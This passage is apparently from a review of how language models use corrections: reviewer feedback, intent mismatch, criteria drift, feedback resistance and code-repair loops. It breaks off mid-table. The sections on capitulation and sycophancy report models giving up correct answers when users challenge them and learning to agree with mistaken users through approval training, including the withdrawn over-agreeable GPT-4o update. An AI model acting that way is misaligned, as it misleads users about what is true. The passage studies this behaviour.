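*3DCodeEdit* (2026) made a cleaner comparison by keeping the request fixed and varying only how much a reviewer reported about the result. It used programs that build three-dimensional objects in the modelling software Blender. The model receives a program's code, but cannot see the object, and is asked to make a change, such as making a chair's backrest taller, and leave everything else alone. An edit succeeds if the new program runs and pictures of the object pass every item on a checklist, including one for the parts that should not have changed.

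Models could revise their edits for up to eight rounds on 312 of these tasks, under four feedback conditions. In the first, the model only reread its own code, and in the second, it saw pictures of its result. In the third, a separate reviewing model inspected the pictures and reported which requirements passed. In the fourth, the reviewing model also reported how the object differed from what each requirement specified. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed.

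| Model | Single attempt | Rereads code | Sees pictures | Pass/fail report | Full description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 64.7 | 71.5 | 76.0 | 75.6 | 85.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.6 | 68.3 | 74.0 | 81.7 | 83.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50.6 | 55.1 | 55.4 | 67.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 36.9 | 42.6 | 49.7 | 59.0 | 65.7 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 26.0 | 31.4 | 33.0 | 43.6 | 50.3 |

The full description gave the best result for every model here, but its advantage over a pass/fail report ranged from 1.3 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 10 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. Opus could apparently work out most of the rest once it knew which requirement it had missed. More thinking time did not make up for a lack of feedback. GPT-6.1 Sol reached 74.7% in a single attempt at its best reasoning setting.

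Part of the reviewer's benefit may come from saying "not yet", which keeps the model revising regardless of what else is in the feedback. The strong models averaged at most 0.6 rounds of revision after looking at their own pictures, but at least 2.7 when a reviewer was involved. This affects the comparison between the pass/fail report and the full description less, because a reviewer was present in both.

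The reviewer did not need to be good at the task. GPT-6 Luna was much worse than the three strongest models at making the edits, but it reviewed their work about as well as they did. This is encouraging for the organiser, who may not be able to write a better notice than the model but can say that the third sentence sounds like an advertisement. The reviewing model had an advantage over her, though, because the request it checked against was already complete.

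### Intentions that the model misreads

In an experiment by other researchers, which a later section describes, models did much worse when the user gave an instruction in pieces over several turns than when the whole instruction came at once. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the models are still able to do the task but answer the wrong request. They split the probability of an answer $R$, given the conversation $C$, into two parts:

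$$P(R \mid C) = \sum_{I} P(R \mid I)\,P(I \mid C)$$

Here $I$ stands for each thing the user might have meant. $P(R \mid I)$ is how likely the model is to give answer $R$ if it takes $I$ to be the request, and $P(I \mid C)$ is how likely it is to interpret the conversation $C$ that way. If the conversation leaves several readings open, the model falls back on what a typical user would mean. A larger model may estimate that meaning more accurately, but this user could still want something else. Liu and colleagues conclude that neither larger models nor better training alone can close the gap.

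The typical reading of the organiser's request for "a notice for a pottery class" may well be a jolly notice. A model can also take her silence as approval. If she asks for the price to be bolder and doesn't mention the tone, the model may infer that she likes the tone, when she hasn't got to it yet.

To test the argument, Liu and colleagues added a mediator, a second model that reads the whole conversation and rewrites it as one complete request. The assistant then answers that request instead of the conversation. The mediator works from a short list of rules. Another model had written these rules after comparing failed conversations with the full instructions for the same tasks, using five examples of each type of task. These are the average scores over coding, database, tool-use and mathematics tasks:

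| Assistant | Full instruction at once | Instruction in pieces | Pieces, with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered roughly 60% of the lost performance for each assistant. Two other aids helped GPT-4o mini far less. A summary of the conversation raised its average to 54.7, and a memory system that retrieves earlier facts raised it to 56.5.

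These gains are large, but they don't establish the argument about typical users. By the end of each conversation, the simulated user had stated every part of the instruction, so the test shows that assistants made poor use of information they already had. The mediator worked from the same text and could not have supplied essential information if it had been missing.

The gain could also have come from removing the assistant's earlier wrong answers, even without any better understanding of the user. The example rules that Liu and colleagues print include an instruction to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's replies, so the rewritten request left those answers out. One test would be to join the user's messages unchanged, without the assistant's answers, and see how much of the gain remains. The rules are also quite general, such as keeping all the numbers and ending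 with the question. They contain little about any individual's way of speaking, which was supposed to be the source of the mismatch.

Whichever explanation is right, the organiser can do the mediator's job herself. After five rounds, she can open a new conversation and write one message with the price, the date, the 150-word limit and a request for a plain tone. She could also include requirements she had never mentioned, which no mediator could do.

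### Editing the answer directly

She could also skip the description and change the text herself. *In-Place Feedback* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) studies a version of this for multi-step reasoning problems. The person corrects the faulty sentence in the model's answer and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues from there. The edit shows exactly where the fault is and what should replace it. It also leaves everything before that point unchanged, because the model doesn't write that part again.

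The researchers compared editing in place with ordinary feedback in a new message, over ten turns, on three sets of difficult questions in mathematics and other subjects. All three models were more accurate with editing on all three sets. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, Gemma 3 4B reached 53%, almost twice its result with ordinary feedback. Editing also used 79.1% fewer tokens, because the conversation didn't keep growing and the model didn't rewrite what was already right.

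Choi and colleagues then used logic puzzles, in which a program can check every cell of the solution, to find the source of the difference. They measured three shares that correspond closely to the repair and damage rates. The share of right cells that stay right is $1-d$. The share of wrong cells that the model fixes after the feedback names them is $r$ for mentioned faults, and the share it fixes without a mention is $r$ for unmentioned ones. With ordinary feedback, the models broke many right cells in the first few turns. Later they broke fewer, but between turns five and nine they also acted on less and less of the feedback. With in-place edits, they kept accepting corrections in later turns and fixed more of the errors that nobody had pointed out.

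All three models were small, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, and no people took part. For the question sets, GPT-5 mini saw the true solution, wrote the feedback and made the edits. For the puzzles, a program produced the feedback and GPT-5 mini only made the edits. The comparison is reasonably fair because both methods relied on the same kind of accurate feedback. However, a person who edits the wrong sentence would make the model continue from a new mistake. Editing can also lose correct work, because in the question sets the researchers deleted everything after the edited sentence, including any parts that were right.

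If "from £15" is wrong in a notice, the organiser only has to delete one word. Tone is harder to fix this way because it runs through every sentence.

### Requirements that appear along the way

So far, the organiser has known what she wants and the difficulty has been getting it across, but people often find out what they want by looking at drafts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Its participants needed criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but had to grade some outputs before they could state their criteria. Grading then changed the criteria. One participant gave an output a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades, though they didn't think it was bad. So even a person who is trying to be helpful can give a correction that doesn't reflect what she thinks.

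Later work has recorded the same thing in detail. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), people used a tool that scores texts against a list of criteria. One participant already had a criterion for blood loss and added the patient's age after noticing that blood loss is more serious in children. Another added criteria for opening sentences and grammar after reading essays in which these seemed to matter. Participants in *iRULER* (2026) wrote their own criteria for revising a text and found logical flaws in the criteria once they applied them to real samples.

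Programmers work in a similar way. In *Programming by Chat*, Tang and Xu (2026) studied 74,998 messages from developers and describe the usual pattern as progressive specification, in which people refine the output gradually instead of specifying the whole task at the start. Complete changes of goal are less common. In the SWE-chat data, the user reversed direction in 4.6% of the sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code, and in 8.0% of the others. The most common type of user kept a stable goal and corrected details. The logs can't show whether those users had wanted each detail from the beginning or only noticed it when they saw it done differently.

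New requirements lower the long-run share of right notices in much the same way as damage does. In the earlier example, with a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 10%, that share was 75%. Suppose that in a further 10% of rounds the organiser looks at a notice that was right and realises that she wants something else. Right notices now become wrong at a rate of 20%, and the long-run share falls to 60%. An experimenter with a fixed checklist would not see this fall. For the organiser, some of those rounds were progress, because she now knows more about the notice she needs.

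It is less clear whether she had the new requirements all along. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) observed that people dropped some criteria and added others while reviewing outputs, and asked how much they were discovering real preferences and how much they were reacting to the particular outputs they saw. If they were partly reacting, the first draft influences which version they finally accept. An organiser who starts with a jolly draft may decide that plainness matters most, while one who starts with a dry draft may ask for warmth, and both could be satisfied even though their final notices differ.

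## Ignored corrections and needless concessions

Suppose the pottery class is on 12 March 2027 and the organiser asks the model to add the day of the week. The model correctly writes "Friday 12 March". She looks at a 2026 calendar by mistake and replies, "Isn't that a Thursday?" If the model changes the notice to Thursday, it capitulates, meaning it abandons a right answer because she objected. Capitulation raises the damage rate. The opposite error is feedback resistance, a failure to act on a clear and accurate correction, which lowers the repair rate. For example, she might write that the price is exactly £15 and get back another draft that says "from £15".

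A model has to judge how far to trust each objection, which makes it hard to reduce ignored corrections without increasing needless concessions, or the reverse. Suppose 80 of 100 objections are justified and 20 are mistaken. A model that acts on 90% of the justified ones and 50% of the mistaken ones ignores 8 justified objections and makes 10 needless concessions. If its developers make it more accommodating, those shares might rise to 97.5% and 80%. It then ignores only 2 justified objections but makes 16 needless concessions, so the total is still 18 errors. To reduce both kinds of error, the model has to get better at telling justified objections from mistaken ones, for example by looking up a disputed date.

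Many of the organiser's corrections can't be wrong in this way. She decides what tone the notice should have, so a model that makes it plainer at her request hasn't given in. Most experiments avoid this complication by using questions with a single right answer.

### Corrections that models fail to apply

In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested how much models would use nearly ideal feedback. This is a different team from the one behind *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*. A solver model answered a question. If the answer was wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, received the correct answer, all earlier attempts and any available worked solution. It then explained the mistake without revealing the answer, and a filter masked the answer if it appeared in the feedback. The solver read the full history of attempts and feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds.

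The five solvers were Llama 3.3 70B, two Llama 4 models, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks covered competition mathematics, general knowledge, science and multiplication. Each loop stopped at the first right answer, so accuracy could not fall, and the experiment did not test whether models give up correct answers when challenged.

Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds and then slowed, leaving every solver below its target. On AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, even the best solvers ended 15 to 25 percentage points short. On GPQA's science questions, the gap was 3 to 8 points. Detailed feedback still helped a lot. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME with it, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong.

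The target is the accuracy of an ideal model that uses all the feedback it receives. Jiang and colleagues define it in words and give no formula, but the definition suggests a simple calculation. If $A$ is the final accuracy and $s$ is the share of remaining errors that come from resistance, then:

$$A_{\text{target}} = A + s\,(1-A)$$

If final accuracy is 90% and resistance to feedback accounts for 70% of the remaining errors, the target accuracy would be 97%. The other 3% would be problems on which the feedback was poor or something else went wrong.

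To find the causes of the remaining errors, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, read the two Claude solvers' exchanges on four tasks. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of the unsolved problems to resistance, with the lowest share on MMLU Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and 100% for both solvers on AIME. The highest percentages come from few problems, though, since AIME 2024 has only 30. Most of the other failures came from bad feedback. In a question about fire insurance, for example, GPT-4.1 mini had the right answer but kept directing the solver away from it. Human annotators agreed with o4-mini's labels in 96% of the cases they checked.

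These percentages are shares of the errors left after ten rounds, so they don't mean that models ignore most corrections. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), which compared revisions of faulty responses with and without feedback, gives a better idea of the usual case. When researchers had planted the faults, a large model fixed 95.6% of them with feedback and 86.3% without. On more natural examples, it resolved 89% with feedback and 70% without, while a small model resolved 53% with feedback and 26% without. The large model therefore used most of the feedback, but about one natural problem in nine remained.

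### Understanding a correction without applying it

When Jiang and colleagues asked solvers whether they understood the feedback, the solvers answered yes in more than 95% of cases, including cases where they then failed to apply it. In one geometry problem, Llama 4 Scout had to find the probability that a random point in a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. It answered 1/4 instead of 1/2 because it treated the region around the centre as a rectangle with sides half as long. After feedback that the region's boundaries are generally slanted, Scout replied that its understanding had changed and described the slanted boundaries correctly. In its next attempt, it treated the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

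A "yes" to such a question is therefore weak evidence that the next draft will be right. The model may reply "You're right, the price is exactly £15" and still write "from £15" in the notice, so the organiser needs to check the notice itself.

The geometry example also shows that "resistance" is a broad label. Scout may have been unable to work out the new region, which looks the same from the outside as refusing the correction. If a model can't carry out a correction, repeating it is unlikely to help the organiser. Changing "from £15" to "£15" requires no geometric reasoning, and *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* reports success rates of about 99% for the strongest models, which suggests that resistance to such simple corrections is now rare.

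Some resistance may be justified. In one of the paper's examples, the question was which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution. Scout answered wheat and cited Norman Borlaug's work. The answer key marks wheat as wrong, and GPT-4.1 mini told Scout to look for an earlier crop, but Scout kept its answer. Borlaug began his work on wheat in Mexico in the 1940s, about two decades before the best-known high-yielding rice appeared, so wheat is at least a defensible answer. If Scout had switched to the expected answer, the experiment would have counted the change as a successful correction, though it would probably have been a capitulation.

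The researchers tried two ways of getting solvers to abandon wrong answers. First, they raised the temperature by 0.15 each round to make the answers vary more. This had little effect, because the new answers were mostly wrong too. Then they combined the rising temperature with a filter. The solver wrote 25 answers, a program removed any that matched an earlier wrong answer, and the next attempt was chosen at random from the rest. This improved accuracy on both multiple-choice and open questions, but accuracy still fell short of the target. On a question with four options, some of the gain may come from elimination, since only one option remains after three different wrong answers.

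The solvers also differed in which questions they got stuck on. Of the 141 five-digit multiplication problems on which at least one of the three Llama models got stuck, all three got stuck on only one. The overlap was much larger on AIME, at 5 of 14. An organiser whose model keeps failing to apply a correction might therefore benefit from trying another model.

### Two ways to measure confidence

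A model that is very sure of its answer might be harder to correct. The first version of *Feedback Friction* tested this idea and rejected it, but the second version found that confidence does predict resistance to correction. The results differed because the researchers measured confidence differently.

In the first version, they averaged the probabilities that the model gave to the tokens of its answer. For an answer of $T$ tokens, where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$, this confidence score is:

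$$\text{confidence} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t\right)$$

High scores predicted correct first answers but did not reliably predict how much feedback would help. One problem with this measure is that most tokens in a worked solution are routine wording, so a model can be sure of almost every token and still reach a different result each time it solves the problem.

The second version used semantic entropy, which measures how much the final answers vary. The researchers drew 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 0.7 and grouped those with the same final answer, ignoring differences in wording. If $q_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the entropy is:

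$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

If all 50 answers agree, $H$ is zero. With natural logarithms, $H$ is about 0.33 if 45 answers give one result and 5 give another, and about 1.61 if the answers split evenly over five results. Low entropy means high confidence. Feedback barely improved accuracy at the lowest entropy, but improved it by roughly 40 to 80 percentage points at the highest. Jiang and colleagues concluded in the version published at the NeurIPS conference that high-confidence answers resist external correction. The second version also keeps the earlier result for token probabilities, so the two findings are compatible.

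This doesn't establish that confidence causes resistance. A model that always gives the same answer is often right, which leaves little room for improvement. Chance also matters more when answers vary. If a model finds the right answer in 20% of its attempts, ten independent attempts will include it 89% of the time, even if the feedback has no effect. A model that gives the same wrong answer 50 times is very unlikely to find the right one by chance. One could separate the effects of chance and confidence by letting the solvers try ten times without feedback and comparing the gains at each level of entropy.

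### "Are you sure?"

Research on capitulation often uses a challenge that contains no information about the right answer. *Are You Sure?* (Laban et al., 2023) describes an early example, the FlipFlop experiment. Ten models completed seven kinds of classification task, and the researchers challenged each answer with a phrase such as "Are you sure?" The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average. Every model became less accurate, with an average drop of 17%.

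Newer models differ much more from one another. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) studied conversational repair, the ways people sort out trouble in a conversation. They gave five models 2,511 solvable mathematics problems and 2,600 that have no answer, such as one that puts minus six crayons in each row. They separately challenged every answer by asking only "Are you sure?", by repeating the answer and asking if it was correct, and by suggesting a wrong answer, as in "Shouldn't it be 36?"

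The table shows what happened on the solvable problems. The ranges cover the three kinds of challenge.

| Model | Right answers kept | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.2–99.5% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97.0–99.7% | about 5–10% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.0–98.3% | 11.8–23.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 (distilled, 70B) | 56.6–69.1% | 62–70% |
| Mistral 7B | 63.1–92.2% | up to 62.1% |

GPT-4o and Phi-4 almost never gave up a right answer, but they also kept most of their wrong ones. DeepSeek corrected about two thirds of its wrong answers and gave up a third or more of its right ones. This is the expected trade-off, although Claude corrected a larger share of its wrong answers than GPT-4o while giving up only slightly more of its right ones. However, Claude's correction rate is based on only about 50 wrong answers. The figures for DeepSeek and Mistral are also uncertain, because the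 final accuracies in the paper's appendix, 37% for DeepSeek and 40% for Mistral, are well below what these rates would produce.

The low correction rates of GPT-4o and Phi-4 differ somewhat from the resistance that *Feedback Friction* measured. "Are you sure?" doesn't identify the error, and "Shouldn't it be 36?" suggests a wrong answer. A model that keeps a wrong answer after such a challenge has failed to find its own mistake, but it hasn't ignored an accurate correction.

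The models were much easier to mislead on the problems without an answer. Claude gave the answer 36 on 1,127 of the 2,600 problems when the challenge suggested it, about 200 times as often as after the other two challenges. GPT-4o hardly ever adopted the suggestion, but after a challenge it replaced 10 to 14% of its correct refusals with wrong answers, compared with fewer than 1% of its right answers on solvable problems. A model can check the suggested 36 by repeating its calculation on a solvable problem, but it has no calculation to repeat when the problem lacks the information needed for an answer.

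The day of the week is more like the solvable problems, because a model can work it out from the date. A question such as "Isn't £15 what most places charge?" is closer to the unanswerable ones if the conversation contains no other prices. The model is more likely to agree with the organiser about the price, and she can learn little from its agreement.

### How models weigh advice

The same model can change its answers too rarely in some situations and too readily in others. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), from Google DeepMind and University College London, separated these two tendencies in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two possible latitudes for a city. It then received advice that supposedly came from another model with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. There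 was no other model, so the researchers could choose whether the advice agreed with the answer, opposed it or was blank. They also showed the model its first answer in some runs and hid it in others.

When the advice opposed its first answer, the model switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. With the answer visible and no opposing advice, it never switched. Seeing its answer also raised the model's confidence by about 21 percentage points, although the answer added no evidence. In a control experiment with a very easy task, the researchers replaced the first answer with a wrong one, and the model changed it 74.5% of the time, so it wasn't simply copying the text above.

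Some switching is sensible, since a good adviser should often change one's mind. Kumaran and colleagues therefore compared the model with an ideal reasoner that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. If $c$ is the initial confidence in an answer and $a$ is the accuracy of an adviser who disagrees, the new confidence should be:

$$c' = \frac{c\,(1-a)}{c\,(1-a) + (1-c)\,a}$$

For example, if a model is 90% confident in its answer and an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees, the model's confidence should fall to 79% and it should keep its answer. With two options, it should switch only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than its own confidence.

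Gemma needed far more confidence than this to keep a hidden answer. With a 70% accurate adviser, it switched more than half the time unless its confidence was above about 96%. A 50% accurate adviser is no better than a coin toss and should have no influence, but that level was still 77%. When the answer was hidden, opposing advice moved the model's confidence 2.6 times as far as it should have, compared with twice as far when the answer was visible. Supporting advice had almost exactly the right effect.

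In an ordinary chat the model can see its earlier answers, so both tendencies operate at once. Attachment to those answers makes it more stubborn, while giving too much weight to opposition makes it easier to sway. Which tendency is stronger may depend on the model's initial confidence. GPT-4o also showed both tendencies in the latitude experiment, although it had held firmly to its answers on the mathematics problems. It got 97% of those problems right, whereas the researchers had chosen latitude questions that it would get wrong about a quarter of the time.

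### Training on approval

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further on human judgements of its answers. People compare answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. If people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, the first model may learn to agree with them even when they are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

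Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and the models trained to predict their preferences sometimes chose a persuasive answer that supported a user's mistake over a correct answer. But the researchers also found some sycophancy in language models before they were trained on human preferences, so that training can't be its only source.

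A case from ordinary use supports this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively agreeable. OpenAI (2025) explained in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal. The company believed that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because it made several changes at once, we can't tell how much the ratings alone contributed.

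Approval training probably encourages agreement, but it doesn't fully explain when models give way. Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest it as a reason why models answer unanswerable problems at all, but they didn't test the idea. All five of their models had been trained to follow instructions, yet some were very firm and others gave way easily. In the latitude experiment, Gemma overreacted only to opposing advice, whereas a general habit of deferring to advice should have made it overreact to supporting advice as well.

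### From concession to oscillation

Giving way once leaves one wrong answer in the notice, and giving way repeatedly can make the answer switch back and forth. Suppose the organiser works with a colleague who has the right calendar. The organiser objects to "Friday", so the model writes "Thursday". The colleague then objects, and the model changes it back. If the model always gives way, this continues until one of the two people stops objecting.

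The organiser can cause the same problem on her own by asking "Are you sure?" after every version. Suppose the model switches between the two days with probability $k$ each time, whether or not the current day is right. The repair and damage rates are then both $k$, so the limit from the earlier formula is 50%, and a notice that starts out right is still right after $t$ challenges with probability:

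$$p_t = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-2k)^t$$

With $k = 0.9$, the probability goes from 100% to 10%, then to 82%, 24% and 70%. With $k = 0.1$, it falls steadily to 90%, 82%, 76% and 70%. The model with $k = 0.1$ changes the notice far less often, but both probabilities approach 50%, because neither the question nor the model's response to it depends on which day is right.

DeepSeek's rates on the mathematics problems imply a less regular version of this. After "Are you sure?", it abandoned 43% of its right answers and corrected roughly 65% of its wrong ones. If those rates held for every challenge, accuracy would settle near 60%, and about half of the answers would change between right and wrong each round. But Lachenmaier and colleagues challenged each answer only once, and a model may behave differently when the conversation already contains several reversals. Because the objections contradict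 each other, it could respond with a question about which calendar the organiser is using.

The oscillation also stops if the organiser objects only when the day is wrong. The model can then accept every objection without harm, since nobody challenges "Friday" once it is back. A model that resisted objections more would alternate less in either case, but if it had already changed the notice to "Thursday", she would find it harder to get "Friday" back.

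## Diminishing returns in code-repair loops

When a language model writes code, a computer can supply the corrections. It runs the program on a set of tests and returns each failed test to the model. For a function that sorts names, a failed test would contain the input list, the expected order and the actual order. The model revises the program and the tests run again, until every test passes or the attempts run out. Chen and colleagues consider code the cleanest setting for studying revision, because tests are easy to run and either pass or fail. The loop also stops at its first success, so it avoids the damage seen in bug-fixing loops without tests.

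Each extra round in a code-repair loop usually repairs fewer programs than the one before. This decline would appear if the models stayed equally good at debugging and the remaining bugs were harder, so it does not by itself establish some researchers' conclusion that models get worse as they continue.

### Repairing a program or writing a new one

Every repair uses a call to the model that could instead go toward a fresh attempt at the problem. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023) compared the two approaches in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?* They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama 13B on HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, and APPS, a harder set from programming contests and job interviews. They matched the number of programs, so if a loop produced 20 drafts and repairs in total, they compared it with 20 programs that the same model wrote independently.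 Either approach solved a problem if at least one of its programs passed the tests.

Repairing programs worked modestly better than generating more of them independently, or no better at all. GPT-4 on APPS did up to 8% better with repair than without. Whether repair helped depended on the split between drafts and repairs. Ten drafts with one repair each solved 1.05 times as many problems as 20 independent programs, while two drafts with ten repairs each solved only 0.97 times as many as 22 independent programs. Olausson and colleagues suggest that with more drafts, at least one is likely to be close to a correct program.

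In these loops, the model explained why a test had failed before it repaired the program. When Code Llama or GPT-3.5 used a stronger model's explanations instead of its own, repair beat independent attempts at every budget. With human explanations, 52.6% of GPT-4's repairs passed, compared with 33.3% with its own. GPT-4 could therefore have repaired many more programs if it had understood what was wrong with them.

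Newer models benefit more from repair. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026) allowed five attempts per HumanEval problem. Llama 3.1 8B still did better with independent attempts (79.9% against 76.8%), but Llama 3.3 70B did better with repair (93.3% against 90.9%) and used fewer than half as many tokens. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the repairs ran at temperature 0 and the independent attempts at 0.8.

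### How quickly the gains shrink

Adnan and Kuhn (2025), in *The Debugging Decay Index*, described the decline with an exponential curve:

$$E(t) = E_0\,e^{-\lambda t}$$

Here $E_0$ is the share of problems the model solves on its first attempt, $t$ is the number of debugging attempts after that, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which effectiveness falls. Effectiveness halves every $\ln 2/\lambda$ attempts. For the 14-billion-parameter model Phi-4, $\lambda$ was 0.768, so effectiveness halved in less than one attempt and fell by about 78% after two.

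The researchers fitted the curve to 18 models, each given six attempts per HumanEval problem, and concluded that most models lose 60 to 80% of their debugging capability within two or three attempts. The fit was excellent for 13 models and poor for three. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved every problem in about two attempts, which left too little data to fit a curve.

The headline figure overstates the decline in debugging. The formula gives Phi-4 an effectiveness of 39% at its first repair, when only 16% of the problems were still unsolved, so "effectiveness" must mean the share of the remaining problems that an attempt solves. The starting value $E_0$ measures the model's success at writing programs from scratch rather than debugging them. It covers all the problems, including the easy ones, whereas the first repair deals only with problems that the model has just failed. Much of the drop therefore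 occurs before the model could have got worse at debugging.

Adnan and Kuhn also tried clearing the conversation and giving the model only the original problem when the curve predicted that effectiveness had fallen by 50% or 80%. The total stayed at six attempts. All nine models in the comparison improved with at least one of the two thresholds. Llama 3.1 8B went from 72.6% to 82.3% with the earlier restart, and DeepSeek Coder V2 from 84.1% to 92.1%. Some of the other gains were one or two problems, and Codestral and Devstral each solved one fewer problem with the earlier restart. The researchers tested only these two thresholds, so it isn't clear that the formula picks the best moment to restart.

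Many coding tools stop after three or five repairs. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann et al., 2026) tested that limit by allowing ten repairs in four published tools and a basic chat loop, each run with three inexpensive models: Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-4o mini. The table shows the percentage increase in completed tasks from each repair, averaged over the models.

| Loop | Task | Repair 1 | Repair 2 | Repair 3 | Repair 4 | Repair 5 | Repair 10 |
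|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic chat loop | writing tests | 266.7 | 92.2 | 11.5 | 12.7 | 5.9 | 0.0 |
| CASCADE | writing tests | 14.3 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| INTERVENOR | writing code | 6.7 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LDB | translating code | 31.7 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| OpenCodeInterpreter, tests in the request | writing code | 4.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
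| OpenCodeInterpreter, no tests in the request | writing code | 871.4 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

The first three or four repairs brought most of the gain in every loop. The last two rows come from the same tool and differ mainly in when the model learned about the tests. When the request left out the tests, the first failure gave the model requirements it had never seen, and the number of completed tasks rose almost tenfold. A large gain from the first correction may therefore largely reflect how much the request left out. The organiser would also see a large gain from her first correction if she mentioned the 150-word limit only after reading a 190-word draft.

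Each tool's curves had a similar shape regardless of the model. With LDB, Qwen started near 30% and Gemma near 85%, yet both levelled off at about the same height. Kiecker and colleagues conclude that the design of the loop and its feedback affects repair more than the choice of model. However, they did not repeat their runs, and stronger models may need fewer repairs.

Later rounds can still help a lot if they reveal something new. *EvidenT* (2026) describes a system that repairs software packages that fail to build. Fixing one error can let the build get further and expose the next, such as a missing dependency. With GPT-5 mini, the system repaired 63 of 219 packages in one round and 118 when allowed up to three.

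### What a failing test adds to another try

A model that gets a second attempt will sometimes succeed regardless of what the correction contains. To isolate the correction's effect, researchers have borrowed the idea of a placebo from medicine. The survey by Chen and colleagues cites one such experiment, which İşcan (2026) reports in *Falsification, Not Exposure*. He used three very small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) and 290 cases in which a model had already failed a problem eight times. Each model then got four more attempts under each of five conditions.

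| What the model saw besides the problem | Cases solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so each attempt was fresh | 26 |
| Its failed program and the details of failed tests | 26 |
| The details of failed tests only | 15 |
| Its failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Its failed program only | 8 |

The placebo was generic advice with the same layout and number of points as the test details but nothing specific to the problem. When the models could see the failed program, they solved 26 cases with the real test details and 11 with the placebo, so they did use the information. But showing them the failed program on its own cut the number of solved cases from 26 to 8, and adding the test details only brought it back to 26.

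Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, ran a similar experiment on 378 basic Python problems, using Qwen2.5-Coder models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and up to eight retries. For the smallest model, repair with test output solved 12.2 percentage points more problems than a single attempt. Asking again without showing the failed program solved 6.1 points more than repair did.

Compared with telling the model only that its program was wrong, showing it test output added 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points for the three models, and none of the differences was statistically significant. İşcan and Verma disagree about whether test output helps. One possible reason is that İşcan kept only cases still unsolved after eight attempts, where a model may need more help than another try. They agree that giving very small models both the test details and the failed program works no better than having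 them start over.

The failed program gets in the way because models tend to repeat it, which Verma calls anchoring. In his tests, models that saw the failed program returned a nearly identical one in 33 to 68% of retries, compared with 2 to 14% when they started afresh. The disadvantage of seeing it shrank from 13.8 points for the weakest model, which solved 20% of the problems on its first attempt, to 1.9 points for the strongest, which solved 71%. This makes sense, because a better model's failed program is usually closer to a correct one.

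Larger models can also stay too close to a failed program when repairing it. In *Does Fault Localization Beat a Fresh Attempt?*, Jha (2026) used failing tests to find the most suspicious lines in a program, then had three models of 26 to 32 billion parameters either rewrite those lines or start again. Each method got 16 attempts at each of 177 failing programs. Fresh attempts solved 40 problems that local edits didn't, and local edits solved 3 that fresh attempts didn't. In almost half of the local edits, the model put back the same lines it was supposed to replace. However, the models did not see the test results during these edits, so the experiment tests whether locating a fault helps, not whether explaining it does.

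Good feedback from another model can help much more. In *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?*, Cupiał, Pobłocki and colleagues (2026) gave open-weight models up to ten attempts at programming-contest problems. The models solved 52.8% on average when they just kept revising, 57.0% with feedback they wrote themselves and 68.7% with feedback from the most helpful model available. The feedback models didn't see the solutions. The 68.7% figure is somewhat optimistic because the researchers picked the best feedback model for each solver after seeing the results, but that selection alone is hard to credit for a 16-point gain over revision alone.

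### Harder bugs or a worse debugger

A success rate can fall from round to round even if the model's ability stays the same, as with the notices that had easy and unfixable faults. Suppose 50 of 100 bugs are easy, with a 60% chance of repair in any round, and the other 50 are hard, with a 5% chance. The table gives the average result.

| Round | Easy bugs open | Hard bugs open | Bugs repaired | Success rate |
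|---|---|---|---|---|
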